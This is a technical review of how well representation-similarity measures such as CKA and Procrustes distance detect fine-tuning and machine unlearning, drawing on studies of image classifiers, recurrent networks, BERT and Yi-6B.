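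That result supports using CKA on fine-tuned models better than the trained-versus-untrained comparison does, although each of these networks was still fully trained separately. The lower score for Procrustes is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues used a different version, in which they rotated one network's activations onto the other's and then averaged the correlations between matched units on held-out images.

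Their results also suggest that measures distinguish networks less well when they allow more freedom in aligning them. A method that only pairs up individual units had a d′ of 3.59, compared with 2.96 for rotations and 2.09 for arbitrary linear maps. This is a reason against allowing rotations when comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy, since their units already correspond when fine-tuning begins.

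### A failure in recurrent networks

Good results on image networks do not hold for every kind of network. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* tested both measures on small recurrent networks whose task was to identify, after a delay, the weaker of two noisy signals. This task combines simpler ones, such as identifying the stronger signal after a delay or the weaker signal without one.

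The team trained one group of networks directly on the full task and used it as the reference. They trained other groups first on some or all of the simpler tasks, then trained most of these on the full task, updating only the input weights. They left one more group untrained. Each group had 72 networks with different settings, and the team compared each network only with the reference network with the same settings. Earlier research on such tasks suggested that networks trained on more of the simpler tasks should be closer to the reference, and that untrained networks should be farthest from it.

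Neither linear CKA nor Procrustes distance showed that order. Untrained networks did not differ significantly from fully practised ones in their distance to the reference (p = 0.92 for CKA and 0.71 for Procrustes). Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares how activations move from one moment to the next, easily separated the same two groups (p = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). Under CKA and Procrustes, networks that differed more in accuracy also looked slightly more similar, the opposite of the expected relation, though this explained only about 1% of the variation.

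The two measures did a little better in another analysis, in which the team compared every group with every other. Networks that shared more of their training tasks tended to look more alike on both measures.

In the test on image networks, Bo and colleagues used one row per image, from a layer where training has already separated the categories. In this test, the representations were traces of the recurrent networks' activity over time, recorded while the signals were still arriving and reduced to their first 20 principal components. While a signal is arriving, it may shape the activity of any recurrent network, trained or not, and so hide what training changed. This is a guess, since the recurrent-network study does not establish why the two measures failed.

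When the team repeated the test on Mamba, a newer architecture that also processes input step by step, both measures did clearly distinguish untrained from fully trained networks (p below 10⁻²⁵). This time DSA showed no significant difference between them (p = 0.75). Whether a measure detects even a full course of training therefore depends on the architecture and on what the rows of the matrix contain, so good results on image networks cannot replace tests on language models.

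### Damage and fine-tuning in BERT

Ding and colleagues ran such tests in 2021 on BERT, an early transformer language model. They deleted principal components from its last-layer activations, starting with the smallest. As they deleted more, they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews and computed the distance between the reduced representation and the original. They counted a distance as detectable once it exceeded the average distance between BERT models pretrained from different random seeds.

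The probe began at 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Linear CKA gives the largest components most of the weight, so it crossed the threshold only when about 23 of the 768 directions in a BERT layer were left. By then the probe had lost more than half of its margin over guessing. Procrustes distance detected the damage earlier, but only after a third of that margin had gone. CCA was the most sensitive of the three, but its sensitivity also led to false alarms. It rated the seventh layers of two models with different random seeds as less similar to each other than the seventh layer is to any other layer of the same model.

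The high threshold partly explains these poor results. Two BERT models pretrained from different seeds are less alike than a model and its fine-tuned copy, because the copy starts from the original's weights. If Ding and colleagues had used the distance between two lightly fine-tuned copies as their threshold, all three measures would presumably have detected the damage sooner. The percentages therefore show the risk of judging a score against the similarity between independently trained models, but they do not measure how much damage a well-controlled comparison would miss.

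Ding and colleagues also built benchmarks that need no threshold. Each uses representations that differ in some known way, with the best-performing one as the reference. If a measure captures what matters for performance, representations it places farther from the reference should also differ more from it in accuracy. The score is the rank correlation between distance and accuracy difference, which is 1 when the two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

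| What varies | Accuracy that the distance should track | Procrustes distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for film-review sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Pretraining seed and number of deleted components | Probe for film-review sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 |
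| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Training seed, in image networks | Corrupted pictures | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuning benchmark comes closest of these to comparing a model with its safety-tuned copy. It uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, fine-tuned on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first without following from it. An example is "the lawyer saw the doctor" and "the doctor saw the lawyer".

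Ding and colleagues recorded the activations only on ordinary sentences, on which the copies behaved much alike. Both measures still detected part of the hidden difference. Procrustes distance did better than linear CKA in most layers, by a statistically significant margin. This is the most encouraging result for finding traces of fine-tuning, because it shows that the measures can detect differences between copies of one model that ordinary test questions would miss.

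Every measure, including CCA, failed on the stress tests. The models were 100 smaller BERTs, from ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds each. On the numerical test, the correlations were not statistically significant at most layers. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because the models' accuracies varied less than on the word-overlap test, or because differences from pretraining masked those from fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but only the first would be a problem when comparing a model with its own unlearned copy, since the two share their pretraining.

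Damaging a network on purpose gives a more direct link between representation and performance. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (Hayne, Jung and Carter, 2024) disabled groups of units in image networks and checked which measures tracked the resulting loss of performance. Procrustes distance and CKA tracked this loss better than the CCA measures, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey.

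### Fine-tuned models in a larger benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. These ranks only show how the measures compared with each other, however, and some of the underlying scores for language models are low.

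Three of the benchmark's six tests use groups of models that differ in their training data. In one, the groups were trained on labels randomized to varying degrees. In another, the training data contained a planted shortcut that revealed the right answer with varying reliability. In the third, the groups were trained with different amounts of augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training examples. Each group had five models with different seeds.

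A good measure should rate two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. A random ranking scores roughly the share of same-group pairs, which is 0.44 with two groups of five and 0.17 with five groups. The paper gives these results for ResNet18, an image network that the team trained from scratch, and for BERT, which it fine-tuned from pretrained models:

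| What differs between groups | CKA, ResNet18 | CKA, BERT | Procrustes, ResNet18 | Procrustes, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of random labels | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Reliability of the shortcut | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Amount of augmentation | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Both measures did worse on the fine-tuned models in every test. The shortcut row is the most worrying for safety work, because a model that relies on a planted cue is a reasonable stand-in for one with a hidden unwanted behavior. Both measures sorted the image networks perfectly by how much their training had encouraged the shortcut, but sorted the fine-tuned BERTs poorly.

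Starting from a pretrained model may not fully explain the difference between the two columns. They also differ in architecture, data and type of input, and each covers only one dataset. In addition, the benchmark's BERTs came from 25 pretraining runs with different seeds, so the measures had to detect the effect of the fine-tuning data on top of differences between starting points. Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned copy would avoid this problem.

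In the random-label test, Klabunde and colleagues included a version of Procrustes distance that is the same as the usual one except that it doesn't divide by the matrix's norm. On BERT, this unscaled version scored 0.86, while the usual one scored 0.49. Apparently, learning random labels changed the overall size of the activations, which linear CKA and the usual Procrustes distance both discard. Researchers who compare a model with its fine-tuned copy have little reason to discard it, so using the unscaled version may be an easy improvement, although it did no better than the usual one on BERT in the augmentation test.

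Two other tests compared BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Scores on both measures correlated little with the gap in accuracy between two models (−0.06 for CKA and −0.14 for Procrustes), but more with how far the models' predicted probabilities differed on individual inputs (0.48 and 0.40). Two models can reach the same accuracy with different mistakes, so this is roughly what one would hope for, and it suggests that a single accuracy figure is a poor way to judge the measures.

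### Equal scores for differently organised networks

The tests so far check whether a known difference shows up in the scores. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) created a difference that should be hard to detect with either measure. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, 20 in the ordinary way and 20 with an extra training goal that made hidden units with the same preferred digit respond alike. Units in the ordinary networks tended to respond to several digits, while those in the altered networks responded mainly to one. Both groups of networks were about 98.5% accurate.

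Both the ordinary and the altered networks were compared with the ordinary networks, and linear CKA averaged 0.976 for each group. A Procrustes score, where higher means more similar, was 0.950 for the ordinary networks and 0.941 for the altered ones, which is not a significant difference. Yet the altered networks had more class-specific connections and did slightly worse on heavily blurred digits, with 28.2% correct against 31.8%. A measure that compares how the units are arranged, instead of how the inputs are arranged, was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.502 for the altered ones.

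The result makes sense because both measures ignore rotations. They compare only how the inputs are arranged, and the same arrangement can arise when the computation is split among the units in many different ways. Bertram and colleagues warn that fine-tuned models could also match on CKA while using different circuits. They did not test any fine-tuned models, and an extra goal designed to reorganise the units is a more contrived change than ordinary safety training. Still, their experiment shows that a CKA near 1 does not prove that fine-tuning left a model's internal workings unchanged.

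### From trained and untrained networks to fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning usually changes a network much less than training from random weights does, so these results may not carry over to unlearned and safety-tuned models, even though fine-tuning is also training. Training creates nearly all the structure that separates a trained network from a random one. A fine-tuned copy starts out identical to the original and usually ends up close to it, and unlearning is meant to leave everything outside the forget set as it was.

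A small change can be as easy to detect as a large one if the scores also vary less, because d′ depends on both the difference in means and the spread. Suppose trained pairs average 0.80 on some measure and mixed pairs average 0.30. A d′ of 3.73 then implies a typical spread of 0.13. Now suppose copies of one model have a similarity of 0.99 to one another after harmless fine-tuning, and unlearned copies have a similarity of 0.98 to those controls. The typical spread would have to be about 0.003 for the measure to separate these two groups equally well.

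Copies that share a starting point may well be that consistent, in which case either measure could work. But a comparison of trained and untrained networks leaves out the spread among such copies, so a d′ of 3.73 there is almost no evidence about whether the measure would detect unlearning. The failure on recurrent networks doesn't answer the question either, because it involves a different kind of network and input.

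The tests on fine-tuned language models are more relevant, and their results are mixed. For copies of a single BERT with very large hidden differences in behaviour, the measures gave rank correlations of about 0.5. They did much worse when the differences were smaller or the starting points varied. Even a correlation of 0.5 across 100 models is too weak to judge a single model, because the measures will put many individual pairs in the wrong order. Someone checking a newly unlearned model usually has only the original, one altered copy and perhaps a few controls.

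## Image classifiers, where unlearning can be compared with retraining

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain, so researchers can test whether unlearning moved the network towards a retrained reference. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025), retraining took 4,667 minutes, a little over three days, while the fastest unlearning methods took about half an hour. The forget set is also easy to define. In most of these studies it is every image of one or more classes, so accuracy on those classes shows whether the outputs have changed.

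Researchers compare the unlearned network with the retrained one in two ways. They can compute CKA between the two networks, or they can compute each network's similarity to the original and check whether the values agree. The second test is weaker because two networks can differ from the original by the same amount but in different ways.

### Similarity to the retrained network

Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. They tried nine unlearning methods to make it forget 100 randomly chosen classes. They then compared the networks' features, meaning the activations just before the final classifier, on other image collections, including one of household and office objects and one of 200 bird species. They also tested the features with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among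 the five labelled images with the most similar features.

The table gives some of the results, with CKA on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Network | Accuracy on forgotten classes (%) | Accuracy on retained classes (%) | CKA with retrained, objects | CKA with retrained, birds | Nearest-neighbour accuracy, birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1 | 76.5 | 89.8 | 82.1 | 43.4 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 75.6 | 100 | 100 | 36.9 |
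| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 76.9 | 91.6 | 84.7 | 43.3 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.5 | 90.7 | 83.2 | 39.0 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.2 | 73.3 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 33.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 10.4 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the network to label each forgotten image with the retained class to which the original network gave the highest probability. DUCK moves the features of each forgotten image towards the centre of the nearest wrong class, and contrastive unlearning mixes them with the features of retained images. Gradient ascent increases the network's error on the forget set.

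The first three methods come close to retraining in accuracy, but not in their features. Pseudo-labelling closed only about 15% of the gap between the original and the retrained network on the bird images, and its nearest-neighbour accuracy was almost identical to the original's. Contrastive unlearning moved the network away from the retrained one, and gradient ascent destroyed the features. After each of the nine methods, the network was still more similar to the original than to the retrained reference.

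A CKA of 100 may be too strict a target, though. The retrained network scores 100 because Kim and colleagues compared it with itself, and a second network retrained from another random seed would score lower. *POUR* gives a rough indication of how much lower, since it compared original and retrained networks on the retained classes, which both had learned. Their CKA was 0.98 out of 1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, but only 0.78 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Some of the distance that Kim and colleagues attribute to failed unlearning may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs, and measuring that variation would take at least two retrained networks.

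Their nearest-neighbour results support the same conclusion and don't depend on matching one particular network's geometry. In a harder version of the test, the team chose to forget the 100 ImageNet classes most similar to the bird collection. Removing them should damage the features for telling birds apart, because few similar classes remain to learn them from. Retraining without those 100 classes cut nearest-neighbour accuracy on birds from 43.4% to 23.9%. Pseudo-labelling cut it only to 37.3%, so the features kept about two thirds of the accuracy that the forgotten classes had added.

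### Forgetting in the final classifier

A network can stop recognising a class without changing its features. The final classifier has one weight vector per class and predicts the class whose vector has the largest inner product with the image's features. Well-trained classifiers tend to show neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather tightly around their mean, the class means spread out as evenly as possible, and each weight vector lines up with the mean of its class.

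Suppose a network with ten classes follows the pattern exactly, with all vectors scaled to length 1. An image of class A then scores 1 for class A and −1/9 for every other class. Reversing the weight vector for class A changes the first score to −1 and leaves the others at −1/9, so accuracy on class A drops to zero. An image of class B now scores 1/9 for class A instead of −1/9, but it still scores 1 for class B, so its predicted class stays the same, as it does for images of every other remaining class. CKA between the old and new features is exactly 1 because nothing before the last layer has changed.

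Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show that this kind of forgetting is possible whenever the original network has reached neural collapse. They confirmed this by running existing unlearning methods on the final classifier alone and got accuracies comparable to those of the full methods. When the methods updated the whole network, the weight vectors of retained classes stayed aligned with their class means, but those of forgotten classes did not.

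In a similar comparison on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that updating every layer gave accuracies close to those from updating only the last layer, and that the two versions had highly similar features. They suggest that training adjusts a few weight vectors because this is simpler than reorganising the features.

One of the two methods in *POUR* makes such a late change on purpose. Just before the classifier, it subtracts from each feature vector the component along the forgotten class's weight vector. On CIFAR-100, this reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 92% to 0 and left accuracy on the other classes at about 77.7%. The method doesn't change the layers that produce the features, so an attacker who can read the activations before the subtraction still gets the original features.

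Gao and colleagues trained linear probes on the features, including labels for the forgotten classes, to measure how much information about those classes remained. They also used a simpler classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. The table gives percent accuracy on the forgotten classes, which were one class of CIFAR-10 and 20 of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

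| Network | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, nearest mean | Tiny-ImageNet, output | Tiny-ImageNet, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 30.4 |
| Random labelling | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 1.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 3.4 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 5.5 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 54.7 |

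Random labelling trains the network on wrong labels for the forget set, and SalUn does much the same but updates only the weights that matter most for that set. SCRUB trains a copy of the original network to match the original's outputs on retained images and differ from them on forgotten ones. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

The retrained network had never seen the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, yet a probe on its features recognised that class 77% of the time. Features that a network learns from cats and horses also help to identify dogs, and the probe is trained on labelled examples of the forgotten class. High probe accuracy after unlearning is therefore weak evidence of leftover information unless it exceeds the retrained network's. By this standard, random labelling and SalUn clearly failed on CIFAR-10, while SCRUB and NegGrad+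 did not.

The test is better at detecting leftover information when more classes are forgotten. With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes forgotten, a probe reached only 30% on the retrained network and at least 24 points higher on every unlearned network in the table. With one CIFAR-100 class forgotten, the probe did better on the retrained network (85%) than on the original (75%), so it could not show whether an unlearned network had retained information about that class.

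These results show that even retraining fails to remove a class if removal means that no probe can read it. For a whole class of images, a more sensible target is that probes can read the class no more easily than they can from a retrained network.

### Why lower CKA is not always better

When no retrained network is available, researchers often compare the unlearned network with the original and treat lower CKA as a sign of better forgetting. Kim and colleagues suggest similarity to the original as a possible substitute for comparison with a retrained network. *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) marks lower similarity to the original as better even though it has a retrained network to compare with.

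Erase at the Core is designed to prevent forgetting from being confined to the classifier. It attaches small modules to several intermediate layers. At each one, it pulls the features of images to be forgotten towards those of retained images, while continuing to train the network to classify the retained images.

The team used linear CKA to compare each network with the original on test images from the forgotten classes, using the features just before the classifier. They also reported the Information Difference Index (IDI), which estimates how much information about the forgotten labels remains in the last few blocks of the network. An IDI of 0 matches the retrained network, and an IDI of 1 matches the original. The published tables give only the absolute value of IDI, so they don't show whether a method removed too little or too much information.

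| Setting | Network | Accuracy on forget set (%) | CKA with original | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 100 bird-like classes | Retrained | 0.00 | 78.7 | 0 |
| | Pseudo-labelling | 0.37 | 94.0 | 0.87 |
| | Erase at the Core | 0.00 | 77.9 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 100 random classes | Retrained | 0.00 | 86.2 | 0 |
| | Pseudo-labelling | 0.61 | 96.0 | 0.78 |
| | Erase at the Core | 0.00 | 38.7 | 0.05 |
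| ImageNet, Swin-Tiny, 100 random classes | Retrained | 0.00 | 89.3 | 0 |
| | Pseudo-labelling | 0.76 | 89.2 | 0.52 |
| | Erase at the Core | 0.01 | 78.2 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, 10 random classes | Retrained | 0.00 | 72.6 | 0 |
| | Random labelling | 31.47 | 44.7 | 0.93 |
| | Erase at the Core | 0.00 | 62.0 | 0.29 |

CKA is most useful in the first group, where the forgotten classes are the 100 in ImageNet most similar to the bird collection that Kim and colleagues used. Pseudo-labelling reduced accuracy on these classes to 0.37%, but CKA with the original network stayed at 94, well above the retrained network's 79. The IDI also indicates that most of the information is still there. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, and CKA can show it without labels or further training.

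The retrained network's CKA with the original is never close to zero, because a network that has not seen a class still responds to the edges, textures and shapes in its images much as the original does. Erase at the Core reached a CKA of 39 on random classes, which is much further from the original than retraining without the data would have produced. In the same row, the IDI is close to its target, so this network resembles a retrained one by the IDI but not by CKA.

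Matching the retrained network's CKA isn't enough to show that unlearning worked either. On Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, pseudo-labelling came within 0.1 of that CKA, but its IDI was about halfway between those of the retrained and original networks. Erase at the Core almost matched the retrained network's CKA on the bird-like classes, yet its features gave a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 45.5% on the bird collection, compared with 43.0% for the original network and 22.8% for the retrained one. By that test, unlearning had not weakened the network's ability to tell birds apart.

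Random labelling on CIFAR-100 is the clearest case against using low CKA as evidence of removal. The unlearned network's CKA was 45, far below the retrained network's 73, but its IDI was 0.93, almost the same as the original network's. It also still classified 31% of the forget set correctly.

Low CKA can also result from damage to the network. Kim and colleagues added random noise to the network during pseudo-labelling, as some privacy methods do. With enough noise, its similarity to the original network fell sharply, but so did its similarity to the retrained network and its nearest-neighbour accuracy.

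Treating zero CKA with the original model as the target can distort a whole ranking. Lee and colleagues combine nine results, one of which is 100 minus CKA with the original, into a single score using the harmonic mean, which one low value can pull down sharply. They don't report a score for the retrained network, but applying their formula to its results on random ImageNet classes gives 57.3. Erase at the Core scored 85.8 and SalUn scored 59.6, both above the retrained network, although SalUn's accuracy on retained training images had fallen to 40%. The team also used this score to choose settings for the competing methods, so some of those methods may have moved further from the original than necessary.

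Replacing 100 minus CKA with 100 minus the absolute gap from the retrained network's CKA would fix the direction of the score. But the Swin-Tiny network that kept about half of the information would still get a perfect score, because the new score measures only the size of the change.

### Scoring the forget and retain sets together

*POUR* separates intended change from damage by computing CKA on the forget set and the retain set. Its Representation Unlearning Score is the harmonic mean of a forgetting term F and the CKA on the retain set, R:

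score = 2FR / (F + R)

F is low if the network's representations are left unchanged, and R is low if they are all scrambled. The score has two versions. If no retrained network is available, F is 1 minus CKA with the original network on the forget set, and R is CKA with the original on the retain set. If one is available, F and R are both CKA with the retrained network. The second version correctly gives higher scores to networks that are more similar to the retrained one, while the first again scores zero similarity to the original on the forget set as ideal.

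The two versions can rank methods in opposite orders, as they do for one forgotten class of CIFAR-10. In the table below, POUR-D is the paper's second method, which trains the earlier layers to imitate the subtraction described above, and fine-tuning is further training on the retain set only.

| Network | Forget-set CKA with original | Score against original | Forget-set CKA with retrained | Score against retrained |
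|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Retrained | 0.26 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| POUR-D | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Measured against the original network, POUR-D scores as well as retraining and better than fine-tuning. But it is barely closer to the retrained network than the original is, even though the original had no unlearning, and fine-tuning is much closer. Fine-tuning has the advantage of using the retained data, which POUR-D does without, but that doesn't change how the finished networks compare. POUR-D moved the forgotten images about as far from their old arrangement as retraining did, but into a different arrangement from the one retraining produced.

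The retrained network's forget-set CKA of 0.26 is also much lower than the 79 to 89 out of 100 on ImageNet, probably mainly because the CIFAR-10 forget set holds a single class. Centring subtracts the class mean, and under neural collapse most of what the network has learned about a class lies in that mean. This leaves only the small variation among images of the same class, which two training runs are unlikely to arrange in the same way. With ImageNet's 100 forgotten classes, the distances between class means stay in the comparison and keep CKA high.

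On CIFAR-100, the original and retrained networks had a forget-set CKA of 0.60, which *POUR* attributes to greater overlap between classes. Sample size may also contribute, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. This network's last feature layer has 512 units. For unrelated noise of that width, the earlier formula for chance-level CKA gives 0.51 with 500 images and 0.09 with 5,000.

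### Successful outputs without a match inside

Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, started instead with unlearning that had worked well by output measures, then looked at CKA. Their forget set was 3,000 individual training images rather than whole classes. Their main score multiplies three terms, one each for the forget set, the retain set and new test images. Each term is 1 minus the gap in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained network, so a perfect match scores 1.

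On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ raised this score from 0.62 to 0.93 for the transformer ViT-Small and from 0.67 to 0.98 for Swin-Tiny. Zhao and colleagues then used CKA to compare the original, unlearned and retrained networks layer by layer. In every pairing, the networks were highly similar in the early layers and differed mainly in the later blocks. The unlearned network was not necessarily closer to the retrained one than the original was. They conclude that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the internal representations of a retrained network.

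If they are right, an unlearned network does not need internal representations similar to a retrained network's, at least when the goal is to match the retrained network's behavior. Many arrangements of features can support the same predictions, and an unlearned network starts from the original's arrangement. Keeping harmless features of that arrangement seems a poor reason to conclude that unlearning failed.

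However, the experiment can't show whether the network still holds information about the forgotten images, because it defines success by outputs. The score above uses only accuracy, and another uses the network's error on each image to guess whether the image was in the training data. In the studies of forgotten classes, some networks passed such tests and still held the information. So the mismatch in CKA could be harmless, or it could be a sign of suppression that the output scores didn't detect.

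Forgetting scattered images is also a hard case for CKA. The retrained transformers still classified about 70% of the forgotten CIFAR-100 images correctly, because they had learned the same classes from other examples. Leaving out those images should therefore change the features only slightly, and differences between training runs could easily be larger. Kim and colleagues limit their own benchmark to whole classes because they say CKA is not sensitive enough to detect the removal of individual images.

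A fairer criterion would compare the unlearned network with several retrained networks, each trained from a different seed, instead of just one. If the unlearned network is as similar to each of them as they are to one another, CKA gives no reason to reject it. If it is less similar, a probe or similar test is needed to find out whether the difference carries information about the forget set.

### Undoing the change with a linear map

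Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), who propose an unlearning method called One-Point Contraction, found that existing methods had in effect applied an invertible linear distortion to the features. Such a distortion can lower CKA without destroying information, like the shrunken direction in the earlier worked example.

An invertible linear change to the features is easy to reverse. Let X be the original network's features on some set of images, one row per image, and let Y = XA be the unlearned network's features, where A is an invertible matrix. Then X = YA⁻¹, so if W holds the original classifier's weights, applying A⁻¹W to Y gives exactly the original scores. Someone who has both networks can run the same images through each and use ordinary least squares to estimate A⁻¹ as the matrix that best maps Y to X. This needs no labels and no further training of either network.

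Real features won't fit a linear map perfectly, so the map should be tested on forgotten images that weren't used to estimate it. If the old classifier recognises these images again, the information was still in the features, whatever the CKA score. One-Point Contraction aims to block this recovery by pushing the features of all forgotten data towards a single point, because no map can separate images whose features are identical.

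## Unlearning in language models

Retraining a large language model is rarely an option, so Xu and colleagues judge unlearning by relearning tests. They measure how far unlearning moved a model's representations, then check how much of the lost performance relearning restores. If the size of the movement shows whether the information is gone, it should predict how much performance relearning restores.

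### Relearning and the four regimes

Most of their experiments use Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, and a forget set of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. They compare gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and random labelling, along with variants that add a term to protect performance on the retain set. Gradient ascent sets no limit on how unlikely the forget set can become, whereas negative preference optimization makes smaller updates as the model's probability for a text falls below the original model's.

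The team applied up to 100 unlearning requests in sequence, each to the model produced by the previous one, and tested relearning after the last.

Xu and colleagues sort the results by whether forgetting is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy collapses on the retain set as well as the forget set, and reversible if relearning brings forget-set accuracy almost back to its original level. Of the four resulting regimes, developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. The boundaries between regimes have no fixed thresholds, and the labels can be loose. Xu and colleagues cite negative preference optimization after six requests at a high learning rate as an example of mild, reversible forgetting, but forget-set accuracy was 71.6% before relearning and 71.2% after it.

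The table gives percent accuracy for Yi-6B after 100 requests, with relearning on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set.

| Method | Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
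| Gradient ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Negative preference optimization | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| Negative preference optimization | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Random labelling | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| Random labelling | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

Gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ left the model almost useless. It failed on both sets, scored 19.6% on a common-sense test with five options per question, about what guessing would give, and scored 0% on grade-school maths problems. Relearning on the forget set raised those two scores to 70.2% and 39.9%, close to the original 73.1% and 39.6%. Abstracts and code are unlikely to have taught the model grade-school maths, so that ability had almost certainly survived gradient ascent.

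When the model relearns on the forget set itself, some of the recovery may be re-teaching. Several scores ended above the original, and Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may act as useful regularisation, but extra practice on the test material would also explain this. Better evidence of recovery comes from a run at 6 × 10⁻⁶, in which gradient ascent reduced forget-set accuracy to zero and relearning on unrelated text brought it back to 65.7%.

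### CKA and recovery

Xu and colleagues plot linear CKA between the original and altered models, layer by layer, on inputs from the forget set. After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate, but CKA was still nearly 1. After 100 requests, CKA remained near 1 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ but fell close to zero in most layers at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and relearning did not restore it.

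This is the best result for CKA in the study of language models. One model had 9.1% accuracy and the other 0%, which hardly distinguished them because both had collapsed on everything. CKA separated them clearly before any relearning, and only the model with high CKA recovered.

The prediction covers very few cases, though. Within one method, a higher learning rate lowers CKA and also makes recovery harder, so the learning rate itself, or anything that grows with it, would have predicted the same outcome. Comparing different methods is a stricter test, and the link between CKA and recovery is weaker there. Xu and colleagues describe the CKA changes from random labelling as moderate and partly recoverable, yet at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ this method did almost as much permanent harm to accuracy as gradient ascent.

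*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) also reports a case where CKA did not fall steadily as unlearning went further. For biology knowledge at the top level of the paper's topic hierarchy, CKA was 0.79 after unlearning with one example, 0.95 with 100 and 0.90 with 10,000. The study's other measures of change rose over the same range.

Xu and colleagues' theory explains only half of the pattern. They treat unlearning as small changes to each layer's weights and show that such changes keep CKA near 1, but a CKA near 1 doesn't imply that the knowledge is still there. In the idealised model of Reisizadeh and colleagues, the fact to be forgotten lies along a single direction of the hidden vector, and losing one direction among thousands barely changes CKA. The high scores may also be somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues use CKA without the correction for small samples, though this bias can't explain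 the scores near zero.

### Removal or damage

In the runs where CKA fell close to zero, gradient ascent had broken the whole model. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the model scored 0% on both the forget and retain sets, and it was still at chance on the common-sense test after relearning. Xu and colleagues also got similar CKA results on the forget set, the retain set and unrelated text, so CKA detected general damage in these runs.

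*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much each prompt token contributes to the output. After catastrophic forgetting, every token contributed little, and the models produced nonsense whatever the input. A plausible explanation is that the text to be forgotten consists mostly of ordinary words, so the training also penalises the model's reliance on those words. If a model's activations no longer depend on the prompt, the distances between activations for different prompts lose their old pattern, and CKA with the original model will be low on any set of inputs.

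Damage to the model also undermines the relearning test. A short round of fine-tuning can't restore a model that has lost the ability to predict ordinary text, so its failure to relearn the forget set is weak evidence that unlearning removed that material in particular. One check would be to fine-tune the damaged model on an equal amount of new text. If it can't learn that either, the failure isn't specific to the forget set.

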